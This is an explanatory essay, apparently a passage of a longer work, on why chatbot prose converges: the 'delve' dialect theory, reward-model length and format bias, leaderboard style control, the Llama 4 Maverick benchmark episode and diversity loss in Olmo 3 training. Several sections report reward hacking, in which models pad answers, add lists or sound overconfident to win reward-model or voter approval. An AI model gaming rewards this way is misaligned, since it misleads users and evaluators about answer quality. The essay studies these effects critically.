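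On 7 April 2024 Paul Graham, an American investor and essayist, posted on Twitter that a stranger's email contained "delve", which he took as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. The post drew more than 17 million views and many objections. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, quotes several replies. One person wrote, "Most of us were taught to use these words in school," and added that Nigerians had used them in formal writing before anyone invented AI. Another pointed out that people who grow up where English isn't spoken often learn its written words first. Others described professors who already suspected African students of cheating when they wrote well.

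Nine days after Graham's post, the journalist Alex Hern linked the word to outsourcing in a Guardian column. Hern argued that AI companies buy much of their human feedback in countries where English-speaking workers are cheap to hire, and that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in writing from England or the US. As a result, Hern wrote, the chatbot writes "slightly like an African". Willison (2024) shared the theory with a technical audience two days later.

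Four things would have to be true for Hern to be right. People from the region must have written or rated chatbots' answers, "delve" must be more common in their English than in other people's, they must have favoured the word while working, and training must have amplified that preference.

### How common the word became

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) counted words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. "Delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in 2020 and 14.38 times in 2024, a 68-fold rise. "Underscores" rose tenfold and "intricate" sevenfold, both from higher starting points.

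Some words become more common for ordinary reasons, as "omicron" did during the pandemic. To isolate the influence of chatbots, Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 write 9,953 abstracts from summaries of papers published in 2020. They kept only the words that had become more common without an obvious reason and that ChatGPT used more often than the papers' authors had. This left 21 words, four of which were forms of "delve".

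ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" 183 times per million words, about 570 times the rate in PubMed as a whole. That is only about once every 5,500 words, so a person would have to read many abstracts to notice. The newer GPT-4o-mini used "delves" only 23 times per million words, but its rate for "underscore" was 1,365, up from 18 in the older model. Juzek and Ward suggest that OpenAI might have intervened or that raters might have tired of "delve", though the method could also have affected the figures. A regional dialect doesn't change that quickly, so even if dialect explains the preference for "delve", the shift to "underscore" needs another explanation.

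### Who did the work

The best-known report of Kenyan work for OpenAI, by Billy Perrigo in TIME in 2023, described people who earned less than $2 an hour labelling harmful text to train a filter that would make ChatGPT less toxic. Their work didn't involve choosing the better written of two answers. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, lists similar tasks on the platforms that thousands of young Kenyans use, including labelling images, filtering toxic content and annotating medical scans. Some African workers may well have rated chatbots' prose too, but these reports are not evidence of it.

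Most of the annotators whose nationalities OpenAI has published were not Nigerian or Kenyan. In an optional survey of the annotators for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. All other nationalities made up at most 39%, so Nigerians and Kenyans can't have been most of those who replied. The sample was also probably tiny. Only 19 people answered a companion survey on job satisfaction, and if the same number answered this one, 22% would be about four people. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 30% of the raters who answered were Filipino, and the group as a whole leaned White and American.

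Different workers may have rated answers for ChatGPT itself. Juzek and Ward found little public information about who does this work for the large companies, so this part of Hern's theory remains possible but undocumented.

### Is "delve" a regional word?

Juzek and Ward looked for their 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which collects samples from many countries, and found no variety of English in which the words were especially common. But most of the samples contain only about a million words. "Delve" occurs once or twice per million words in ordinary news and on Wikipedia, so a national sample might contain one or two examples. The corpus is too small to reliably detect even a threefold difference in the word's frequency between Nigeria and Britain.

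Ugwuanyi checked a much larger collection of online news. "Delve into" was most common in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. Ugwuanyi concludes that the evidence doesn't support Hern's claim, and that people projected the word onto Africans because of existing beliefs about whose English counts as proper. The figures undermine the idea that the word is distinctively African, but they don't quite refute Hern, who compared Nigerian business writing only with that of England and the US. Nigeria could rank below Malaysia and still be well above Britain, and news is a different kind of writing from business writing.

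A dialect also has grammar and idioms as well as words, and chatbots should have picked up some of these if annotators had passed their dialect on. Ugwuanyi describes an experiment in which the linguist Maria Kuteeva asked ChatGPT-4 to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English and got a caricature that borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin. Another linguist, Christian Mair, found that ChatGPT often slips into American English even when asked for British.

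A supporter of the theory could reply that companies' rules keep most regional features from reaching the model. Ugwuanyi cites interviews with annotators from six countries, including Kenya and Nigeria, who felt constrained by quality rules based on Western norms. Such rules would screen out unfamiliar grammar but probably not "delve", a standard English word.

In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, the writer Marcus Olang' recognizes his own balanced sentences, linking phrases and em dashes in the chatbot's prose. He attributes them to a school system that trained millions of people to write very formal English. If so, Kenyans and ChatGPT may write alike because both learned from the same sort of formal writing, and annotators need not have passed anything on. The resemblance can harm people. Pan African Review gives the examples of a novelist seeking a foreign publisher, an employee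 whose email a reader dismisses as ChatGPT's, and a student accused of cheating.

### Do raters prefer these words?

There is better evidence that the words enter during post-training. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the post-trained model's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, although the first figure rests on only one or two occurrences. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used all but one of them more often than the human authors had.

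Juzek and Ward think preference data is the most likely cause. But the post-trained model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so comparing it with the base model can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

Juzek and Ward have also tested raters directly in two studies. In the first, they recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of abstracts about the same research, one of which contained at least three of the 21 words. The 607 usable ratings showed no significant preference overall. When "delve" was in the opening sentence, raters chose the version without these words about 58% of the time. The researchers suspect that some participants already knew the word's reputation. The test was also somewhat biased against the words, because the researchers had told ChatGPT to include them whether or not they fitted.

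The second study was larger and more careful. Its 400 participants came from countries where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia. Llama wrote hundreds of abstracts from the same notes, and the researchers paired abstracts of similar length, one with many of the words that post-training had boosted and one with few. After discarding careless responses, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

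Juzek and Ward call this result highly significant, but their test treats every rating as independent, although each person gave up to 20. They also ran an analysis that allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its estimate is again 52.4%, but the uncertainty they report implies a 95% range of about 49% to 55%, which includes 50%, meaning no preference. (The published significance test for that analysis compares the figure with zero, when it should compare it with 50%.) The preference may be real, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

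Even a firm result would be weak evidence about dialect, because the study had no British or American raters for comparison and Juzek and Ward had removed every abstract containing "delve" or any of the other 20 words. They acknowledge this gap and offer two other possible reasons why raters might prefer these words. One is that raters tend to be young, and most of the words were already becoming more popular before chatbots existed. The other is that raters may be in a hurry and take an impressive word as a sign of quality instead of judging the content. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by showing the same pairs, differing in a single word, to Nigerian, Filipino, British and American raters, with and without time pressure.

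### How small a preference would be enough

Amplification is the easiest part of the theory to defend, and the arithmetic is the same as for oak. Suppose the reference model used "delves" as rarely as PubMed's authors did. Making an answer with the word 570 times as likely relative to one without it takes a reward lead of

β · ln 570 ≈ 6.3 · β

That lead corresponds to raters choosing the answer with "delves" 65% of the time at β = 0.1, but only 53% of the time at β = 0.02. A preference too small for Juzek and Ward to detect reliably could therefore have produced all of the overuse of "delve", if the KL penalty was weak and the reward model learned the preference accurately.

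### Why averaging doesn't predict rare words

The calculation still only works if some raters like the word. Suppose raters compare an abstract that "explores" a topic with one that "delves into" it. If most have no opinion, or if half like "delve" and half dislike it equally, the two rewards are about equal and "explores" remains the more common word. Averaging therefore doesn't explain why a model would use a rare word hundreds of times more often than people do, and typicality bias would favour "explores".

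The overuse of rare words therefore needs another cause, such as a shared liking for impressive vocabulary or example answers that contained such words. The same applies to words that became common in later models' output. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models such as DeepSeek and GPT-5 use "via" and "beyond" especially often in the titles of scientific papers. Most models also use "the" and "of", two of the most common words in English, less than human authors do.

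The dialect explanation can also be checked against other languages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared a model's continuations of texts with human ones. In English, the model used "emphasize" 5,180 times and the human writers used it 16 times. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), summarizing this work, notes that a verb meaning "emphasize" was among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. If companies tune their models mostly in English, a preference learned in English could carry over to other languages in translation. An English dialect could then have started the habit, but the idea that carried over, drawing attention to importance, isn't specific to any region.

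### "Not X but Y"

A second habit, the "not X but Y" construction, is even harder to trace to a region. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, gives the example "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Epanorthosis is the classical name for a speaker's self-correction, which Cicero used against Catiline. Boggia counted "not X but Y" and two similar constructions in human writing and in texts by three sizes of Claude.

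| Genre | People, per 10,000 words | Claude models, per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Informal answers to questions | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |

On these figures, the models use the construction more than people do in speeches and less in informal answers. Only these two differences were significant at the usual threshold, and neither would be after correcting for seven tests. The human speeches, by Lincoln and Jefferson among others, are also from another era.

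The counting method may distort even that. When Boggia checked a similar detector on Italian, 82% of its hits in model text were genuine, but only 17% of its hits in human text were, because people often use "not" and "but" without correcting anything. If the English detector makes the same errors, the corrected rates for informal answers would be nearly equal, at about 1.4 for people and 1.1 for the models, and the overuse in speeches would be several times larger than the table shows.

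The habit also exists in Mandarin, where no dialect of English can directly explain it. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied *bushi X, ershi Y*, the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", in 5,285 answers from five commercial models. The models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as it appeared in a collection of human writing on other prompts. The researchers classified 307 of the models' uses by whether the context called for a correction. They found that 1.3% were wrong and 52.8% were unnecessary, while a third of 33 human uses were unnecessary. In one answer, a model wrote that Lionel Messi's World Cup title was not "because he finally won", a view that nobody had put forward. A language model acting as judge preferred this sentence even though it called it slightly odd logically.

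Peng and colleagues also looked for the source of the preference. Three of five reward models usually scored "not X, but Y" above the same sentence rearranged as "Y, not X", while one did the reverse. The chosen answers were more likely than the rejected ones to contain the construction, by 14.7% in the preference data for Tülu 3 and 26.5% in the data for Olmo 2. The construction became more frequent from base model to SFT in all five families of open models they examined, and again with DPO in the two families that had a DPO version. But 10 of the 12 open models still used it less than people did, so these models don't fully reproduce whatever makes commercial models use it so heavily.

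Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, tracked a related construction, "rather than", in papers on language technology. Its rate rose from 0.13 per thousand words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. They also had models write whole papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. Given titles and abstracts from 2019, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, used the phrase about as rarely as the original authors, at 0.08 per thousand words. The rate was 1.62 for GPT-5.6, 1.98 for GPT-6, and between 0.72 and 0.89 for three recent Claude models.

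This timing fits poorly with the dialect theory, since the phrase became a habit in OpenAI's models well after the outsourcing that Hern described. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that both human raters and GPT-4 and GPT-4o favoured the phrase in public preference data. Telling a model to be honest also made it use the phrase more. They conjecture that a rater scores an answer higher for disowning a claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism", but doesn't see how tiresome the phrase becomes across a long text. This fits what two researchers reported as readers. Each found only about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying, and seldom the same ones, but each found at least one annoying use in about half of the 2026 papers.

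A preference for a phrase in the data doesn't always make a model use it more, though. Tülu 3 8B used "rather than" no more after DPO than after SFT in papers based on recent abstracts, and hardly at all in those based on older ones.

Dialect could explain the construction only if some group of annotators used it unusually often in English and the habit somehow carried over to Mandarin. None of these studies identifies such a group. Schooling is a more plausible explanation, since people in many countries learn that contrast makes writing persuasive, but that explanation doesn't depend on dialect.

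### Differences between companies

If annotators' backgrounds shape house style, companies that recruit annotators in different places should have chatbots that write differently. For Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka compared hundreds of short texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini and found that the two chatbots' styles differ. She used Delta, a method for identifying authors by how often they use common words, in which a smaller distance means a closer match. A sample of ChatGPT's texts had a distance of 0.92 from ChatGPT's full set and 1.49 from Gemini's. A sample of Gemini's texts had a distance of 0.84 from Gemini's full set and 1.45 from ChatGPT's. ChatGPT wrote "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar", and Gemini did the reverse.

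Models also differ in how they tell stories. In a study of more than 50,000 stories, described in 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, GPT models overused dream sequences, Gemini tended to describe characters from the outside, and Claude's plots escalated very little. The models' stories still resembled one another more than human stories did.

Chatbots from different companies also favor some of the same words. Juzek and Ward collected 32 words that earlier research had linked to chatbots, and Meta's post-training had increased the use of 28 of them. Meta may have hired raters whose tastes were similar to those of OpenAI's raters, or its models may have learned from text that already contained the words.

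A company can also give its chatbot a mannerism on purpose. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his team added more em dashes because users liked them, and that there were now too many. The programme also reports a rival theory, that chatbots picked up the dash from millions of older books scanned by AI companies. The em dash is one of the marks that Olang' recognized from his own schooling, so without Altman's remark it might have seemed good evidence that Kenyan annotators had taught ChatGPT to write.

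## Length bias and the rewards for longer answers

Much of what people recognize as chatbot writing is its format. For example, a chatbot asked whether frogs hibernate may produce six paragraphs, a bulleted list, bold type and a summary. Length bias is one explanation for this, and it doesn't depend on regional dialect. Raters and model judges tend to score longer answers higher, so reward models learn to use length as a shortcut for predicting those scores, and reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot write more.

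Some of the preference for longer answers is reasonable, since they often contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu et al., 2025) splits a judge's preference into a part that doesn't depend on length and a part that reflects how much information the answer contains. In the paper's experiments, length influenced the judges through the information part. But a chatbot can add words much more easily than information, so a reward model that rewards length itself encourages padding.

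### Rewarding nothing but length

In the best-known experiments on length bias, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used RLHF to train small Llama models on three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains answers to general questions, with the answers compared by people, and Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains pairs of answers written by a model, which was instructed to make one answer in each pair worse. Answers became longer on all three, and on WebGPT the average rose from 100 tokens to 230.

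To find out how much of the increase in reward came from length, the researchers sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. A model that had learned to write better answers should get higher rewards even for answers of the same length. On WebGPT, gains within bins made up only 2% of the total increase. The share was larger on Stack, probably because answers there were already close to the length limit before training.

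Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

Here len(y) is the answer's length in tokens and L is a target, set between 120 and 250 depending on the dataset. The reward is highest when the answer is exactly L tokens long. Language models, used in place of human raters, compared the resulting answers with those from the SFT model.

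| Dataset | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the reward models. The judges may have been biased toward longer answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the model trained only on length averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the one trained on the learned reward. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers produced longer text (141 tokens), but it won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty ruled out easy ways to add length, such as repetition, so the model learned to write more descriptively.

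Raters chose the longer answer in only 56% of the WebGPT comparisons, yet the correlation between length and the reward model's scores was 0.72 among answers to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues followed the reward models through training and found that they never became confident about most pairs. Where they did become confident, they mostly favoured the longer answer, even in many cases where the rater had chosen the shorter one. The small imbalance in the data led to a strong preference for length because length was easier to learn than the raters' other reasons.

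Removing the imbalance from the data had mixed results. On WebGPT, it cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On Stack, RLHF with the balanced data shortened the chatbot's answers from 203 tokens to 148, so RLHF doesn't have to make answers longer. The judges preferred these shorter answers to the standard RLHF model's answers 57% of the time.

### What fills the extra space

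Length bias alone predicts more words of any kind. To see which kinds earn a reward, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite chatbot answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. For instance, a sentence naming three benefits of exercise became a numbered list of them. Four reward models, three commercial language models and three people per pair then chose between the versions.

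The reward models chose the list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across the five features tested, their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. They differed most often on vague answers and answers full of jargon, in more than half of cases. They differed least often on lists, in about 15%, because people liked the lists too.

Lists and padding may therefore have different causes. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward lead of 0.64, which multiplies the odds of a list by about 600 at β = 0.1. The preference also applies to almost any request, unlike a preference for patient frogs, which affects only frog stories. Very little data may be enough to create such a preference. In *From Lists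 to Emojis*, a reward model developed a significant bias towards a format when less than 1% of its training examples were biased.

The reward model's preference for vague answers looks more like an error than a reflection of human taste. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements lose fewer comparisons because they are harder to prove wrong. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short.

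Length bias does not easily explain chatbots' hedging, because reward models penalize at least one kind of hedge even though it makes answers longer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers and scored them with five reward models. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced their accuracy at picking it by an average of 22.6%. A chatbot trained on such scores should learn to make broad claims confidently and admit doubt less often. It is less clear whether length bias explains closing summaries. They add length with little risk of a new error, but neither study tested them separately.

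### Current judges and reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues had a model pad correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. They checked how often reward models preferred each version to a wrong answer of ordinary length. Padding shouldn't matter, because a long correct solution is still better than a wrong one.

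An older reward model, from the OpenAssistant project, did no better than chance when the correct answers were concise and much better when they were padded. Several newer reward models had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to eliminate the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

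Results for language models acting as judges are mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost no verbosity bias in any of 21 judges, but warns that other tasks or scoring instructions could give a different result. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. All five identified when a longer answer was more complete with 88% to 100% accuracy.

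If length bias were a major cause of sameness, these corrections should have made newer chatbots more varied. But Qiu and colleagues found that repetition within models mostly grew between 2024 and 2026. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because companies rarely publish their reward models, and some of those models may still favour longer answers.

### How leaderboards adjust for style

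Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes. Companies advertise their rankings, so voters' tastes can influence how companies train their models, even if the votes are never used to train a reward model.

In August 2024 the site's operators introduced a correction, explained in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds style to the formula:

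P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ · z)

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in style between their answers, and γ is how much that difference sways voters. For length, z is a rescaled version of

(len_A − len_B) / (len_A + len_B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Similar terms cover headings, bold type and lists, which chatbots produce with formatting symbols called Markdown. The computer estimates the models' strengths and the style effects together, so each model's strength reflects how it would do against an opponent with the same style.

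Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If the rescaling is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival's wins about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists.

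These effects are small in a single vote but moved some models a long way in the rankings.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Markdown controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After the correction for style, three models that had tied for sixth place ranked fourth, eleventh and eighteenth. The correction can be unfair. LMSYS points out that explaining its reasoning may make an answer both longer and better, and the formula would then attribute some of that quality to style.

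*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies a similar idea to an automatic ranking by predicting which answer a model judge would prefer if both were the same length. This raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, so the model judge had probably given length more weight than human voters did. The leaderboard described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) controls for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

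LMArena later extended its own correction to cover emojis and tone. According to Arena's *Sentiment Control*, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. These results fit poorly with the averaging explanation, which predicts an even-tempered voice.

### The Llama 4 that users couldn't download

On 5 April 2025 Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 Maverick model. The announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena but attributed it to an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), and fell to fifth with style control. The version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it. The Decoder cautions that many models' scores were close together, so the thirty-place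 gap may exaggerate the difference in votes.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, in which the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in criticizing free public votes, gives an extreme example. Asked what time it was, the model produced bulleted options, bold text and emojis but no simple answer. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog complained that the model usually began by praising the question and often took more than 1,000 words to answer a simple one. Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) called the experimental model's character "juvenile" and the released model's tone reasonable.

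LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also changed its rules. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimized for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the release. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which also has models on the site. Testing many variants inflates the best score even if all are equally good. If the scores of 27 equally good variants varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest would on average be about 20 points too high. If the variants differ in style, keeping the winner also selects the style that voters like, without any training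 on their votes.

The experimental Maverick was verbose and formulaic but not bland. Optimizing for a crowd's approval gave it a conspicuous personality that many readers disliked. The case also suggests that one company can give closely related models quite different voices, though rival companies would still converge on a format if they all optimized for the same votes.

### Why companies don't fix the prose

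Lambert argues in Interconnects that developers rarely select for good writing. It is harder to measure than correct code, and most users want to take in an answer quickly. Companies often pay annotators by the item, which encourages them to move on from an answer that takes time to appreciate. Developers also train chatbots to be neutral, while the best writing tends to have a clear opinion.

Good prose hasn't paid well either. Lambert gives the example of GPT-4.5, which wrote slightly better than its predecessors, but OpenAI soon withdrew it because it was slow and expensive. He thinks no company is ready to give up skill at mathematics or coding for slightly better writing. The writing model released in August 2026 is a small exception.

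The argument that companies neglect style does more to explain why generic prose persists than why chatbots write alike. If companies merely neglected style, each chatbot might drift in its own direction. Something has to push them the same way, such as a preference for length and lists that their raters share.

### Answers of equal length

Length bias can't explain why models give the same one-word answers, or why their haiku about incarceration open almost identically, because the task fixes the length in both cases.

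Length bias could still explain a shared voice if that voice comes mostly from padding and formatting. To train a small Llama model to be brief, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens it wrote. Its answers became shorter but also more confident in tone, and it got fewer trivia questions right. The same training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

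The reward model also favored confidence, so sounding sure was another way to score well once length was penalized. If rival companies' reward models share this bias, length penalties could make all their chatbots less wordy but equally assured in tone. This is a conjecture, because the experiment used one chatbot and one reward model and didn't compare voices.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models score an answer higher or lower depending on how closely it resembles the writing of particular language models. Removing a single direction from the reward model's internal representation of an answer reduced length bias but worked poorly on this sensitivity to style. A short answer might therefore still earn extra reward for sounding like a certain chatbot.

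Comparing models from several companies that give brief answers would help settle the question. Researchers could ask each model for two-sentence answers, mix in some written by people, and have readers guess whether a person or which company's model wrote each one. If readers could pick out the models' answers but couldn't tell the companies apart, that would suggest the models share a voice even in short answers.

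## Supervised training data and the Olmo 3 models

A chatbot could also get its style by copying the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If a small group of contractors following one guideline, or one or two older models, wrote all of those answers, the chatbot should write like them even before any rater compares its answers.

SFT makes the examples as probable as possible by maximizing

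average of ln π(y | x)

where y is the example answer to prompt x and π is the model in training. With unlimited data, the average is highest when the model gives each answer as often as the examples do. If 90% of the example frog stories are about a patient old frog, the ideal model writes about one 90% of the time. Maximizing a reward can turn a slight lead into near unanimity, but perfect imitation keeps the proportions it finds. So if imitation makes a chatbot repetitive, either the examples were repetitive or the imitation was imperfect.

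It is usually imperfect. Most datasets have only one answer per prompt, and a model that memorized them would give that answer every time. How varied a model's answers to a new prompt are depends on how it generalizes, which the formula doesn't determine.

### From contractors to teacher models

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors wrote many of the prompts as well as the answers. They made up some prompts freely and based others on uses that customers had described when applying for access. OpenAI screened the contractors, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Such measures help 40 people work consistently, but probably also make their writing more alike. OpenAI hasn't published the answers, so outsiders can't check how alike they were.

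Ouyang and colleagues then trained their model on these examples for 16 passes. It began to overfit after the first pass, meaning it got worse at predicting examples it hadn't seen, but raters preferred the results of longer training.

Olmo 3 shows how far model-written examples have replaced human-written ones, at least in open projects. Its Think models, which reason at length before answering, learned to imitate about 2.3 million examples written by two "teacher" models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Its Instruct models, which answer directly, learned from about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Each set is more than 150 times as large as OpenAI's set of 13,000 examples by 40 people, but the Think set may well be less varied because only two models wrote its answers.

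If chatbots get their style by imitating example answers, chatbots from companies that use different examples should write differently. Their use of em dashes fits this prediction. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that em dashes were common in DeepSeek V3's output and absent from Llama's, although companies train their base models on similar text. The paper attributes the difference to post-training, but em dash counts can't show how much of it comes from example answers and how much from rewards.

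### Thirteen models from one base

The most detailed evidence comes from the Olmo 3 models that Ettinger and colleagues released. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of them, all with 7 billion parameters: the base model, three successive versions each of Think and Instruct, and six models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Each model answered each prompt 16 times, and the prompts came from 15 tasks, including mathematics, summaries and stories. The researchers measured semantic diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity between answers to the same prompt.

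| Training line | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The figures are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks. This measure makes later stages look milder, because they have less diversity left to remove. DPO removed 23 of the 62 percentage points that Instruct still had, more than a third, but only 4 of Think's 38.

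Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep early loss of variety to its two teachers, which are related models that give answers within a fairly small range. A student that imitates them learns that range. Instruct's examples came from more sources, so it kept more variety until DPO.

The researchers acknowledge that Instruct's SFT started from the Think model, which had already been through SFT, rather than from the base model. Instruct's own SFT therefore reduced the loss from 62% to 38% rather than causing it.

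In one respect this strengthens the case that the training data is responsible, since the same method that had made the model's output less varied made it more varied when the examples changed. But besides the change in the number of teachers, Instruct's examples left out the reasoning and added tasks such as calling other software. Perhaps any new material would increase the variety of a model's output when it had just become very narrow.

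The 93% of variety kept by the models trained only by reinforcement learning is also limited evidence that this kind of training preserves variety. Their rewards covered mathematics, code, instruction following and general tasks, and gave little or no guidance about how to tell a story. These models had also learned much less than Think, and a model that training has barely changed will keep most of its variety. They solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

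Some of the variety that Think and Instruct lost consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again on six tasks with checkable answers, this time counting only correct ones. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the fall in diversity remained, so most of it reflected less variety among correct answers. On a programming test, less than 10% remained, so nearly all the lost variety had been mistakes.

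### Better stories of fewer kinds

Stories can't be marked right or wrong, but the researchers estimated how many different kinds each model wrote. Their measure, the Vendi score, starts from a table of the cosine similarities between all 16 answers. If λ₁ to λ₁₆ are the table's eigenvalues divided by 16, the score is

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ · ln λᵢ)

The score is 1 if all 16 answers mean the same thing and 16 if no answer resembles any other. If the answers were eight copies of one story and eight copies of a completely different one, two of the λ values would be 1/2, the rest would be 0, and the score would be 2.

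The base model's stories scored 6.9 for variety, while those of the finished Think and Instruct models scored about 2.6. But the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The models trained only by reinforcement learning kept nearly all the base model's variety and won about half of their comparisons. The judge is also a chatbot and may favor chatbot prose, but a preference above 97% suggests that many of the base model's stories were bad. Nobody knows how much of the drop in variety came from losing those bad stories.

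The table gives semantic diversity for three of the tasks.

| Model | Stories | Contested topics | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 0.408 | 0.279 |
| Think after SFT | 0.240 | 0.100 | 0.083 |
| Think after DPO | 0.205 | 0.089 | 0.059 |
| Think, finished | 0.199 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Instruct after SFT | 0.276 | 0.141 | 0.223 |
| Instruct after DPO | 0.225 | 0.096 | 0.075 |
| Instruct, finished | 0.202 | 0.090 | 0.072 |

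On stories, both lines were down by about half after SFT, and DPO took less than a tenth of the original diversity in each.

As Think's stories grew more alike in meaning, a length-adjusted measure of their distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Part of that rise may simply reflect less repetition. Conjecture's *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* reports that base models often get stuck repeating the same few sentences. A model that stops doing this will use more distinct phrases even if it isn't more inventive.

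### Too few lighthouses

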